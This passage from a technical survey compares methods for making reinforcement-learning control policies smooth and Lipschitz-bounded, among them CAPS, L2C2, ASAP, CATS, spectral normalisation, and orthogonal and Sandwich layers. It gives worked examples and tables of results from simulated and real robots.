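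One remedy is to subtract points from the reward for abrupt actions. This penalty affects the policy only indirectly, through the estimated value function. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which it increased oscillation when rewards were sparse. Another remedy is to filter the policy's output. When Mysore and colleagues put filters behind a trained network in their simple system, a moving average caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a finite impulse response filter caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned to control a system without the filter's delay.

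### A penalty on differences between proposals

Mysore and colleagues' own method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), adds two terms to the ordinary loss L_RL:

L = L_RL + λ_T ‖π(x_{t+1}) − π(x_t)‖ + λ_S ‖π(x̃_t) − π(x_t)‖.

The temporal term compares the proposals at two successive time steps. The spatial term compares the proposal at x_t with the proposal at an artificial neighbour x̃_t, which the training software creates by adding Gaussian noise to x_t. The noise's standard deviation σ reflects the expected measurement error. Training averages both terms over batches of recorded observations.

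The weights λ_T and λ_S determine how much smoothness counts relative to task performance. Suppose an autopilot π(x) = kx has a task loss of (k − 2)² and a penalty of λk². The total is smallest at k = 2/(1 + λ), which is 1.6 for λ = 0.25. A larger weight makes the policy less sensitive but worse at steering. The weight alone doesn't set a limit on k, because the best k also depends on how quickly the task loss rises as k falls.

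To compare policies, Mysore and colleagues calculate the frequency spectrum of the recorded actions and combine it into a smoothness score,

Sm = (2 / (n·f_s)) · Σᵢ Mᵢfᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the amplitude of the component with frequency fᵢ, n is the number of components and f_s is the sampling frequency. Lower scores mean smoother actions. Doubling either the size or the frequency of an oscillation doubles its contribution, so a large slow swing can score the same as a small fast one. Other studies use the average change between successive actions, or the average of its square.

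These measures cover only the states in the recording, and the scores depend heavily on the set-up. When the common algorithm PPO trains Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without any penalty, Kwak and Hwang report a score of 1.709 and Ahn and colleagues report 1.162.

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with four training algorithms. With the DDPG algorithm, CAPS cut the score on a pendulum task from 47.6 to 7.09 (in thousandths), but the return fell from −146 to −188 because the pendulum reached its goal more slowly. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, CAPS cut PPO's score from 6.09 to 1.60, and the average return rose from 3,735 to 4,257.

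They then flew a real quadrotor. The table compares their policies with a conventional PID controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose developers had carefully tuned its reward for smoothness.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
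| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight but had a larger tracking error. The reward also differed, so the penalty may not account for the whole reduction. The spatial term alone gave smooth but inaccurate flight, and the temporal term alone gave more accurate but rougher flight.

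After the move out of simulation, the score rose about twentyfold with the temporal term alone, from 0.056 to 1.10, and almost as steeply with the spatial term alone, from 0.021 to 0.37. Mysore and colleagues had expected the temporal term to degrade more. With both terms, the score rose about eightfold.

### Change per time step and change per unit of state

The temporal term looks like a Lipschitz condition, and several papers present it as one. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, define the distance between two states in an episode as the number of time steps between them. Kwak and Hwang likewise set the distance between successive states to 1. The Lipschitz inequality then becomes

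‖π(x_{t+1}) − π(x_t)‖ ≤ K,

which bounds the change per time step, whatever distance the state moved. Counting steps also doesn't give a proper distance between states. If a ship has the same speed, position and heading at steps 3 and 10, the formula puts that state at a distance of 7 from itself.

Suppose the temporal bound is 1 degree of rudder per step. A policy with a slope of 1,000 satisfies it on a calm day, when the heading error changes by 0.001 degrees between readings, but a compass error of 0.01 degrees would change that policy's proposal by 10 degrees. A 4-degree jump in the heading error can break the bound even if the policy's Lipschitz constant is only 0.5. Reading the compass twice as often roughly halves the change per step without changing the policy.

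A bound on the state does imply one over time if the observation moves by at most δ per step: a policy with constant L_π then changes its proposal by at most L_π·δ. The reverse doesn't follow, and with several inputs there is a further reason. Ahn and colleagues write the rate at which the proposal changes as

J·(ds/dt) + J·(dε/dt),

where J is the policy's Jacobian, s the state and ε the sensor noise. The temporal penalty acts on the first part, the sensitivity in the direction in which the system actually moves. Noise can point in any direction. For example, the policy π(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 100x₂ looks gentle as long as only x₁ changes, but it multiplies any error in x₂ by 100. Such a policy can have temporal smoothness (along the path) without spatial smoothness (in every direction).

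Even so, Ahn and colleagues prove that a temporal penalty has a spatial side effect. Suppose the system can reach the same next state s′ from two states, u and v. The penalty pulls π(u) and π(v) towards π(s′), and therefore towards each other. If u and v are independent draws from the states that lead to s′, and m is the average proposal over those states, then

E‖π(u) − π(s′)‖² = ½ E‖π(u) − π(v)‖² + ‖m − π(s′)‖².

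The last term can't be negative, so, averaged over all next states, the squared difference between the proposals at u and v is at most twice the temporal penalty.

What this implies about neighbouring states depends on the dynamics. If only one state can lead to each next state, u and v are identical and the inequality is trivial. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't by itself imply spatial smoothness, but they conjecture that nearby states often share possible next states. To test this, they built CATS, which keeps a squared version of the temporal term, drops the spatial one, and increases the penalty's weight linearly from zero to its final value during training. On most tasks, its policies were about as sensitive to added noise as those of several methods with an explicit spatial penalty. The exception was a lunar lander trained with SAC, another common algorithm.

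Their noise tests also show that a spatial term helps when observations are very noisy. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, with PPO, CATS had a better smoothness score than CAPS under clean observations (0.407 against 0.505). Under the heaviest noise, up to half of each input's normal standard deviation, CAPS had the better score (0.961 against 1.116), though CATS still had a slightly higher average return.

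### Penalising zigzags

The CAPS temporal term treats a steady turn and a zigzag alike. The rudder sequences 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0, 2, 0, 2 both change by 2 degrees at every step. Lee and colleagues' method, Grad-CAPS, penalises the change in these changes instead:

‖(a_{t+1} − a_t) − (a_t − a_{t−1})‖.

The penalty is now zero for the steady turn and 4 for each reversal in the zigzag. Lee and colleagues call this a Lipschitz condition on the policy's derivative, but the derivative here is a difference between time steps that ignores how far the state moved. The penalty doesn't limit the change per step either, since a rudder that moves by 20 degrees every step also receives no penalty while it keeps moving at that rate.

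Lee and colleagues noticed that a policy could still lower this penalty by making all its changes small. They therefore multiply the penalty by tanh(1/|δ|), where δ = a_{t+1} − a_{t−1} is the net movement over two steps (a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero). This is meant to make the penalty independent of the scale of the actions and larger for zigzags, whose net movement is small. For a single action between −1 and 1, however, the correction has little effect, because |δ| is at most 2 and the factor stays between about 0.46 and 1.

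In a test of the CAPS and Grad-CAPS penalties, a policy had to follow a target moving along a cosine wave. Without a penalty, the average reward was −16.6 and the average change between actions was 0.29. CAPS produced the smoothest path, with an average change of 0.09, but it cut off too much of the wave and its average reward was −20.7. Grad-CAPS had an average change of 0.17 and the highest average reward, −14.2.

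### Neighbours from recorded transitions

For the spatial term, the difficulty is choosing the neighbours. Gaussian noise of a fixed size may be negligible for one input and enormous for another. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, takes the scale from the data. If the system moved from x_t to x_{t+1}, the training software draws

x̃ = x_t + u·(x_{t+1} − x_t),

with a separate random number u between −1 and 1 for each input. The neighbours fill a box centred on x_t with x_{t+1} at one corner. If the ship's heading error changed by 0.2 degrees and its speed by 0.1 metres per second, the neighbours differ from x_t by at most those amounts. An input that didn't change gets no variation at all, so this sample doesn't test the policy's sensitivity to it.

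L2C2 stands for "locally Lipschitz continuous constraint". Its loss divides the difference between the policy's outputs at x_t and x̃ by the largest absolute value of u, plus a small constant. This difference is the squared Hellinger distance between the two probability distributions from which the policy would draw its action during training. The divisor measures distance as a fraction of the latest movement. A neighbour at the corner therefore counts as about 1 away whether the ship turned by 0.2 degrees or by 20, so the loss doesn't correspond to a fixed number of rudder degrees per degree of heading error.

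In Kobayashi's tests with noisy observations, the average score on Ant was 2,724 without a penalty, 2,763 with L2C2 and 911 with CAPS. The average change between actions was 0.635, 0.531 and 0.002 respectively, so the action under CAPS was almost constant, like the fixed rudder. But Kobayashi used the default weights from CAPS's public code, while Mysore and colleagues had tuned theirs for each task. The collapse is therefore better evidence of the effect of a badly chosen weight than of what CAPS can achieve.

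L2C2 preserved the return partly because it smoothed rather little. Kobayashi and Yamanaka traced this to three faults in the implementation and corrected them in a redesign, L2C2-v2:

- With 50 inputs, the largest of 50 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.98. Nearly every neighbour therefore counted as distant and received the smallest weight. The redesign rescales the distance according to the number of inputs.
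- The Hellinger distance levels off at 1, so its gradient vanishes when two outputs differ most. The redesign uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.
- Averaging over a batch gives the worst samples no priority. The redesign uses T·ln Σ exp(ℓᵢ/T), where ℓᵢ is the weighted penalty on sample i and T is the batch average. With two samples whose penalties are 1 and 9, the worse one gets 83% of the weight instead of half.

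On three simulated tasks with two algorithms each, the redesign produced smoother actions than unpenalised training in all six cases and a higher return in five. Adding any single correction to the original did not improve it significantly. On Ant, where the reward depends on speed, larger weights made the motion smoother but reduced the return.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka also trained a policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and kept the smoothness terms already in its reward. Over ten trials on the real robot, L2C2-v2 reduced joint speeds, torques and mechanical work, and its tracking error did not differ significantly from the unpenalised policy's. When they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over with the unpenalised policy but kept walking with the smoothed one. They show the fall in a video but don't report how often it happened.

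Kwak and Hwang object that both CAPS and L2C2 use artificial neighbours that the robot may never encounter. Their January 2026 method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. It adds a second network output, p, that predicts the next proposal from the previous observation. One loss term, ‖π(x_t) − p(x_{t−1})‖², pulls the policy towards the prediction, and a second trains the predictor to match the policy. A third term is a variant of the Grad-CAPS penalty.

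The predictor can learn only the average proposal over the states that might follow, so the first term penalises variation around that average. If the next state is fully predictable, a perfect predictor matches the policy, and the term is zero however steep the policy is. Kwak and Hwang prove that, with bounded noise, the states that can follow the same state and action lie close together. Their theorem on the proposals assumes a Lipschitz constant for the policy, so it doesn't show that training achieves any particular value.

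With PPO, ASAP reduced Hopper's smoothness score from 1.709 to 0.179, while the return fell from 2,902 to 2,691. On Walker, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.345 and the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128. When a simulated Franka robot arm had to reach a target, its average position error fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average return barely changed, but the return varied twice as much between runs. Kwak and Hwang suspect that the penalty sometimes kept the policy from exploring enough to learn the task.

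### Penalising the gradient

Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP), a method for walking robots that He and Nakamura describe, need no neighbours. During training, the policy draws its action a from a probability distribution π(a | x), and the method penalises how quickly the logarithm of that probability changes with the observation:

E‖∇ₓ log π(a | x)‖².

If the policy adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ to its average action, the expectation equals the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, divided by σ². With one input and one output, a slope of 2 gives a penalty of 16 when σ is 0.5, but only 4 when σ is 1. Training that also adjusts σ can therefore lower the penalty by making the actions more random, without making the average action less sensitive.

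The gradient describes the policy only in an infinitesimally small neighbourhood. In Kobayashi and Yamanaka's comparison, LCP caused jitter on a double pendulum under observation noise with one of the two algorithms, which they attribute to the neighbourhood being so small. They had chosen LCP's weight only so that training would run without problems on that task, so a better weight might have prevented the jitter.

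He and Nakamura replace the single limit with a direction-dependent one on the stiffness of the robot's joints, K_p(I − αJ). The designer specifies the maximum stiffness in each direction as a matrix K_max, factors it as K_max = MMᵀ, and adds the penalty

E[max(0, ‖M⁻¹K_p(I − αJ)‖ − 1)²].

The penalty is zero while the policy stays within the limit, so training doesn't push the stiffness lower than necessary. But the units in the formula don't match. The penalty starts when the stiffness exceeds M, which for a single joint is √K_max, so a specified maximum of 100 would become a limit of 10.

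He and Nakamura trained a Unitree G1 humanoid and compared the directional limit with a scalar limit of 2 on the Jacobian's norm. Lower scalar limits made the robot unstable. In simulated walking, action jitter (the average third difference of the actions over time) was 4.13 without a penalty, 3.52 with the scalar limit and between 3.03 and 3.19 with three versions of the directional limit. Jitter in the joint velocities rose from 1.68 without a penalty to between 1.84 and 2.03 with one. The average energy measure fell from 7.58 to 5.09 with the scalar limit and to between 4.77 and 4.99 with the directional ones, although the spread was often as large as the differences. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes energy use as higher with the directional limit than with the scalar one.

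When a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to the real G1's hand was dropped, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the directional limit and 2.4 seconds without a penalty. The rotation rates measured as the robot stepped on soft pads were also about half as large with the directional limit. The paper reports no hardware results for the scalar limit, so it remains unclear how much of this improvement comes from setting limits by direction.

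### Smoothness against return

Ahn and colleagues ran most of these methods under the same conditions, with ten training runs each. The table gives average results for Hopper with PPO and Ant with SAC.

| Method | Hopper return | Hopper smoothness score | Ant return | Ant smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,658 | 1.162 | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.471 | 3,482 | 2.264 |
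| L2C2 (original) | 2,704 | 1.502 | 2,927 | 2.276 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,309 | 0.578 | 3,609 | 1.940 |
| ASAP | 2,780 | 0.441 | 3,588 | 1.383 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.222 | 4,251 | 0.557 |

The 95% confidence intervals on the returns extend about 200 to 900 points either side of the average, so many of the differences in return may be due to chance. The large differences in smoothness are more reliable. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for these experiments but took the settings for CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP from Kwak and Hwang, so retuning those four methods might narrow their gap with CATS.

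Comparing returns at equal smoothness is a fairer test. Ahn and colleagues varied the weights of the CAPS temporal and spatial terms separately until each term alone gave the same smoothness scores on Hopper and Walker. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but the temporal term preserved much more of the return under strong smoothing. This fits the Jacobian analysis, since a spatial penalty also suppresses sensitivity that the policy needs to recover from a disturbance.

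The timing of the penalty also matters. On Ant with SAC, keeping the penalty weight at its final value throughout training gave a return of 2,572 and a score of 0.290, while raising it gradually gave 4,251 and 0.557. The policy trained with the gradual increase was less smooth but learned to walk much better, perhaps because it was freer to try abrupt actions early in training.

Smoothing doesn't always reduce return, as Walker's improvement with ASAP shows. Kobayashi suggests that on Hopper a smoother policy avoids risky exploration that would make the robot fall. The gain can be larger on hardware. Ahn and colleagues trained a Franka arm in simulation to hold its hand near a target, then tested the best policy from each method on 36 real targets. The hand stayed within 10 centimetres for one second in 8% of the trials without a penalty, 50% with CAPS and 72% with CATS. At 5 centimetres,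 the rates were 3%, 0% and 17%, so CAPS never succeeded despite having the best smoothness score on the real arm.

### Between the sampled states

All of these penalties are averages or weighted sums over sampled observations, while a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair of observations anywhere in the region. Two policies illustrate how much these measures can differ when x is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. The ramp π(x) = 0.1x has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. The hard threshold, which jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

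The CAPS spatial term, as Mysore and colleagues write it with an unsquared distance, gives the ramp and the threshold the same average penalty. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 changes x by about 0.08 on average, so the ramp's average penalty is 0.008. The noise moves x across zero with a probability of about 0.08/20, or 0.4%, and the threshold's penalty for each crossing is 2, so its average is also 0.008.

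Squaring the differences, as CATS does in its temporal term, would help, making the average penalty 0.0001 for the ramp and 0.016 for the threshold. But a modest gain in return could outweigh even 0.016, and the penalty drops to zero if the training data never come near the threshold. A ship's policy trained only on heading errors of up to 10 degrees could have such a jump at 30 degrees without affecting the loss.

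Kobayashi started from a constraint on the largest ratio in each neighbourhood and replaced it with a sampled average because finding the maximum would take too long. The redesign's weighting towards the worst samples narrows the gap between the average and the maximum, but it can act only on neighbours in the sample. Ahn and colleagues tried widening the coverage by adding noise to the next state in their temporal penalty. This lowered both the policy's sensitivity and its return on the lunar lander and the pendulum.

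A penalised policy can exceed its limit even under ordinary conditions. In one of He and Nakamura's simulations, the hand's specified maximum stiffness was 200 newtons per metre. When they applied a constant force of 40 newtons, the hand moved only as far as it would at a stiffness of about 400. The policy receives the robot's last five states, but the penalty covers its sensitivity to only one of them, which may explain part of the excess. He and Nakamura describe their limit as a soft constraint. An engineer who needs a guarantee must still compute a certified upper bound for the finished network, or use a network whose construction enforces one.

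## Building the bound into the network

A network's architecture can keep its Lipschitz constant at or below a chosen limit L for every setting of the weights. Any policy that training produces then meets the limit, whatever the algorithm or data, and the bound also holds for states that never occurred in training.

Many of these designs start from a network g with a constant of at most 1 and scale it. Barbara and colleagues use

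π(x) = √L · g(√L · x),

which has a constant of at most L. Inside g, each layer has a constant of at most 1, and so does their composition. The designs differ in how they hold the layers to 1, and this choice can decide whether the policy learns its task at all.

### Dividing by the largest singular value

Spectral normalisation stores a free matrix A for each layer and computes with W = A/‖A‖, whose largest singular value is 1. Calculating ‖A‖ from scratch at every training step would take too long. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead run one round of power iteration each time they evaluate the network. They keep the vector u from the previous round and compute

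v = Au/‖Au‖, ρ = ‖Aᵀv‖, u = Aᵀv/ρ,

where ρ is the estimate of ‖A‖. One round is usually enough to keep up, because the weights change only slightly between steps. Because ρ may still be slightly too low, W can end up with a norm just above 1, so the finished network's norms need a final check.

Weight projection sets a ceiling instead of a fixed norm. After each training update, the software replaces W with

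W / max(1, ‖W‖/c),

where c is the layer's limit. If c is 2, a matrix with a norm of 3 shrinks to a norm of 2, and a matrix with a norm of 1.5 stays as it is. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, uses this rule for networks that predict the consequences of actions.

Limiting the sensitivity of some layers doesn't limit the sensitivity of the whole network. Gogianu and colleagues found that spectrally normalising every layer of their value networks made their Atari agents worse. Normalising only the layer before the output raised one agent's average score over 54 games from 358% to 720% of the human reference, but the weights in the other layers could still grow. In tests on simplified versions of the games, the partly normalised networks were often no smoother than ordinary ones, and they attribute most of the gain to a change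 in how the weights are updated. An agent described as "spectrally normalised" may therefore have no enforced limit on its sensitivity.

### Sensitivity lost between the layers

Even when every layer is normalised, the network's actual Lipschitz constant is usually well below L. Suppose one layer preserves the first component of its input and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the opposite. Each matrix has a norm of 1, but together they shrink every input to a tenth of its size. With these layers, a designer who sets L to 10 gets a policy with a constant of 1.

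Dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value leaves the other singular values below 1. Misalignment between layers, which makes the product bound loose, therefore makes a normalised policy less sensitive than the bound permits.

Training may align the layers better, but ReLU limits how much. For example, a ReLU network with weights (1, −1) and (1, 1) computes |x|, and each of its weight matrices has spectral norm √2. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by √2, so the network then computes |x|/2, which is half as steep as the limit of 1 permits.

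A wider hidden layer doesn't help. When x is large and positive, only neurons with positive incoming weights are active, and when x is large and negative, only those with negative incoming weights are. The two groups share each matrix's maximum norm of 1. Let p₁ and p₂ be the norms of their incoming weights, and q₁ and q₂ the norms of their outgoing weights. The slopes on the two sides are at most p₁q₁ and p₂q₂, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ ≤ 1. If both sides are equally steep, neither slope can exceed 1/2. A policy that should increase engine thrust equally with distance on either side of a target could therefore respond at most half as steeply as the bound permits.

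### Orthogonal layers and MaxMin

An orthogonal matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so it preserves the length of every vector, as Luo and colleagues show:

‖Wδ‖² = δᵀWᵀWδ = ‖δ‖².

The singular values of a square orthogonal weight matrix are all 1, so it passes every direction to the next layer without shrinking it. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions, but it can preserve lengths in the rest.

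Gradient descent would normally push a matrix away from orthogonality. The Cayley transform avoids this by calculating W from a square matrix P whose entries can take any values:

A = P − Pᵀ, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of W is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The factors I − A and I + A commute, so WᵀW = I. For example, let P be a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. W remains a rotation as training changes the 0.5.

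The transform can't produce every orthogonal matrix. Luo and colleagues note that it misses those with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half-turn. They also describe Björck orthogonalisation, which starts from any suitable matrix and moves it towards the nearest orthogonal one. Its simplest version repeats

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This brings a singular value of 0.8 to 0.944 after one round and to 0.995 after two.

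Even with orthogonal weight matrices, ReLU still discards the signal of every neuron that is off. MaxMin, an activation that Younger uses, instead sorts the neurons' values in pairs, replacing a and b with the larger and the smaller of the two. Sorting either leaves a pair as it is or swaps it, so MaxMin passes on small changes without shrinking them.

A network with normalised layers can compute |x| exactly if it uses MaxMin. The first matrix turns x into x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin sorts them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the second matrix subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Both matrices have norm 1, and the network's Lipschitz constant is also 1.

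MaxMin has a kink where a = b. Younger's planner needs smooth networks, so he writes the maximum and minimum as ½(a + b ± |a − b|) and replaces |a − b| with √((a − b)² + δ²). The Jacobian of this smoothed version has two eigenvalues for each pair, one equal to 1 and the other between −1 and 1, so the Lipschitz constant is still 1. A small δ makes the curvature high, because it grows as 1/δ.

### Sandwich layers

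Holding each matrix to a norm of 1 is sufficient for the network's limit but not necessary. The unnormalised |x| network meets a limit of 1 with two matrices of norm √2. Sandwich layers permit such combinations by constraining the matrices on both sides of an activation together. In Barbara and colleagues' notation, a layer computes

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Here σ is an activation such as ReLU or tanh, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. A and B come from a version of the Cayley transform for rectangular matrices, and an exponential keeps the entries of Ψ positive. Training can therefore adjust all the underlying parameters freely.

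The proof that the layer's constant is at most 1 uses the same slope property as LipSDP, the semidefinite method for certifying finished networks. Let the layer's input change by δ. The activation's inputs then change by u = √2 Ψ⁻¹Bδ, and its outputs by some vector p with pᵢ(uᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron. Write q for Ψp. Multiplying each inequality by the square of the corresponding entry of Ψ and adding them up gives

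‖q‖² ≤ √2 qᵀBδ.

The layer's output changes by √2 Aᵀq. Because AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared length of that change is

2‖q‖² − 2‖Bᵀq‖² ≤ 2√2 qᵀBδ − 2‖Bᵀq‖² = ‖δ‖² − ‖δ − √2 Bᵀq‖² ≤ ‖δ‖².

The output therefore never changes by more than the input does. In the |x| network, Ψ is the identity, B is the column (1, −1)/√2, and A has two columns, (1, 1)/√2 and (0, 0). With ordinary ReLUs, the layer outputs |x| and 0, and |x| keeps its slopes of ±1.

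According to Barbara and colleagues, Sandwich layers can represent every network whose LipSDP bound is within the limit, including all those built from linear layers of norm 1. The trained policy can be converted into an ordinary network, so the construction adds computation only during training.

### Limits that vary with the observation

LipsNet, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single global limit with one that varies with the observation. It divides the output of an ordinary network h by the norm of that network's Jacobian J, then multiplies by K(x), the output of a second network that a penalty keeps small:

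π(x) = K(x) · h(x) / ‖J(x)‖.

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. When K is constant and h is linear, the policy's local Lipschitz constant is essentially K.

The formula doesn't guarantee this anywhere else. If K varies, its slope adds to the policy's. ReLU causes a worse problem, because the Jacobian jumps when a neuron switches. Suppose K is 1 and h(x) is 1 + x below zero and 1 + 2x above it. The policy's output then drops from about 1 just below zero to about 0.5 just above it, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers both sides. K(x) is therefore a target for the slope at x and doesn't certify an upper bound on the slope in a region around x.

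LipsNet must also calculate a Jacobian for every observation. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, preferred a global limit partly for that reason. They also call their own network LipsNet, but it works by rescaling the weights.

### A pendulum and a video game

Barbara and colleagues tested whether such limits help a policy withstand faulty observations. In a pendulum experiment, they compared unconstrained networks with Sandwich networks that had about the same number of parameters, using ten training runs for each limit. When measurements were perfect, a limit of 4 made little difference to the average reward, which was −157 with the limit and −153 without one.

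They then delayed the measurements by 0.1 seconds. In a separate test, they searched through the simulator for the small measurement errors that would reduce the reward most. In the trajectories they show, the unconstrained policy failed to keep the pendulum upright in either test. The policy with a limit of 4 succeeded in both and wobbled only slightly under these measurement errors. Apart from the overly strict limit of 3, robustness declined gradually as the limit rose.

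They compared the layers on the Atari game Pong, in which a policy sees the screen and moves a paddle. The score is the difference in goals, from −21 to 21. They tried limits of 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100, with four training runs each, and perturbed the image with uniform random noise, attacks limited in the ℓ2 norm, and attacks limited in the ℓ∞ norm. The last three columns of the table give the smallest perturbation that made the policy lose on average. Larger numbers are better, but numbers in different columns aren't comparable.

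| Layers | Limit | Empirical estimate | Clean score | Noise | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
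| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

With a Lipschitz limit of 10, the Sandwich policies gave up about half a goal in clean games and withstood ℓ2 attacks at least ten times as large as unconstrained policies could. With a limit of 100, they handled random noise barely better than unconstrained policies.

Spectral normalisation produced no winning policy at any Lipschitz limit up to 20. Its networks left much of the permitted sensitivity unused, with an estimated Lipschitz constant of only about 6 under a limit of 20, whereas the orthogonal networks reached about 9 under a limit of 10. Both estimates come from gradient ascent, so the true constants may be higher.

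Low sensitivity alone can't explain the poor Pong scores. The normalised policies with a limit of 20 had an estimated sensitivity of 6.05 and lost nearly every point, while the Sandwich policies with a limit of 10 had a similar estimate, 6.90, and won nearly every point. Barbara and colleagues conclude that normalised layers confine training to a small set of functions that doesn't include the good policies. This explanation also fits the results for the orthogonal policies with a limit of 10, which used more of their permitted sensitivity than the Sandwich policies but played slightly worse.

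Slow training may explain part of the gap, since the spectrally normalised policies improved far more slowly and every design used training settings chosen for an unconstrained network. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The attacks on Pong maximised the change in the policy's output at each frame instead of the loss in score, so a better attacker might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

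### Bounded certificate functions

Two later studies used bounded networks for tasks other than proposing actions. Younger's planner repeatedly approximates its learned model with a linear one and improves the plan until the plan converges. On one navigation task, the planner ran out of iterations on 33–44% of steps with unbounded models and on 2–29% with a limit of 1.5. He trained only one model for each task and limit, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

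*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses bounded layers to certify a controller. A control Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the controller always makes V fall, except very near the target, a system that starts in a region where V is below a certain value never leaves that region. The verification software divides the state space into boxes and evaluates V at the centre of each. The known limits on how fast V and its derivatives change then bound the values elsewhere in the box.

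For an inverted pendulum under disturbances, the verified region filled 59.52% of the state space with spectral normalisation, 61.31% with orthogonal layers and 73.75% with Sandwich layers. An older method that also trained neural networks reached 28.57%. For a cart balancing a pole, the choice of layer made almost no difference, and the verified region filled 5.34%, 5.30% and 5.40% of the state space, in the same order.

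These percentages measure how much of the state space the certificate V covers. The controller was also a bounded network, but the percentages don't measure its sensitivity or how well it would perform with faulty observations. The limit also restricts the controller more than the certificate. If V is a valid certificate, so is 0.01 · V, so in principle V can be scaled down to meet any limit. Scaling down a controller's output changes what it does, and an autopilot that turns the rudder a hundredth as far will no longer steer the ship. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest a larger limit for the controller.

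### From a sensitivity bound to a limit on lost reward

Wu and colleagues derive a guarantee about performance from the policy's constant. They study behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded decisions of an expert. Suppose every observation may be wrong by up to ε, in the worst way for that state. If the policy's constant is L, the expected total reward falls by at most

α · L · ε.

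The total is discounted, which means that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. For a policy that always proposes the same action for the same observation,

α = (1/(1 − γ)) · (L_r + γR_max L_P/(1 − γ)).

The derivation assumes that every reward lies between 0 and R_max, and that each unit of change in the state or action changes the reward by at most L_r and the probabilities of the next state by at most L_P. An observation error changes the action by at most Lε. Each unit of that change lowers the immediate reward by up to L_r. The changed action also makes a worse next state more likely, which can reduce future reward by at most R_max/(1 − γ), the largest total any policy could collect. Adding up the loss over all future steps gives the outer factor 1/(1 − γ).

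For an autopilot with L = 2, a compass error of 0.5 degrees, γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, L_r = 0.1 and L_P = 0.01, α is 1.9, and the compass error can reduce the total reward by at most 1.9 out of a possible 10. This bound is relative to the same policy with perfect observations, so any loss from imitating the expert badly is additional.

Another version of the theorem replaces L with the local constant at a single state. Unlike the global constant L, the local constant isn't safe to use, because a policy can be insensitive in one state and very sensitive in the states it reaches next.

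To control L, Wu and colleagues rescale each weight matrix to a trainable size. They measure size by the ℓ∞ norm, which for a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. They add a penalty when the product of the sizes exceeds the chosen limit. Training may therefore end slightly above the limit, but the product is still a certified upper bound on L for the trained network.

The policies were tested on three simulated robots and on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The perturbations were random noise and two kinds of trained attack, of size 0.03 for the robots and 0.10 for CartPole. The table gives the average reward without noise and under the most damaging perturbation.

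| Task | Limit | Ordinary cloning, clean | Bounded, clean | Ordinary cloning, worst case | Bounded, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

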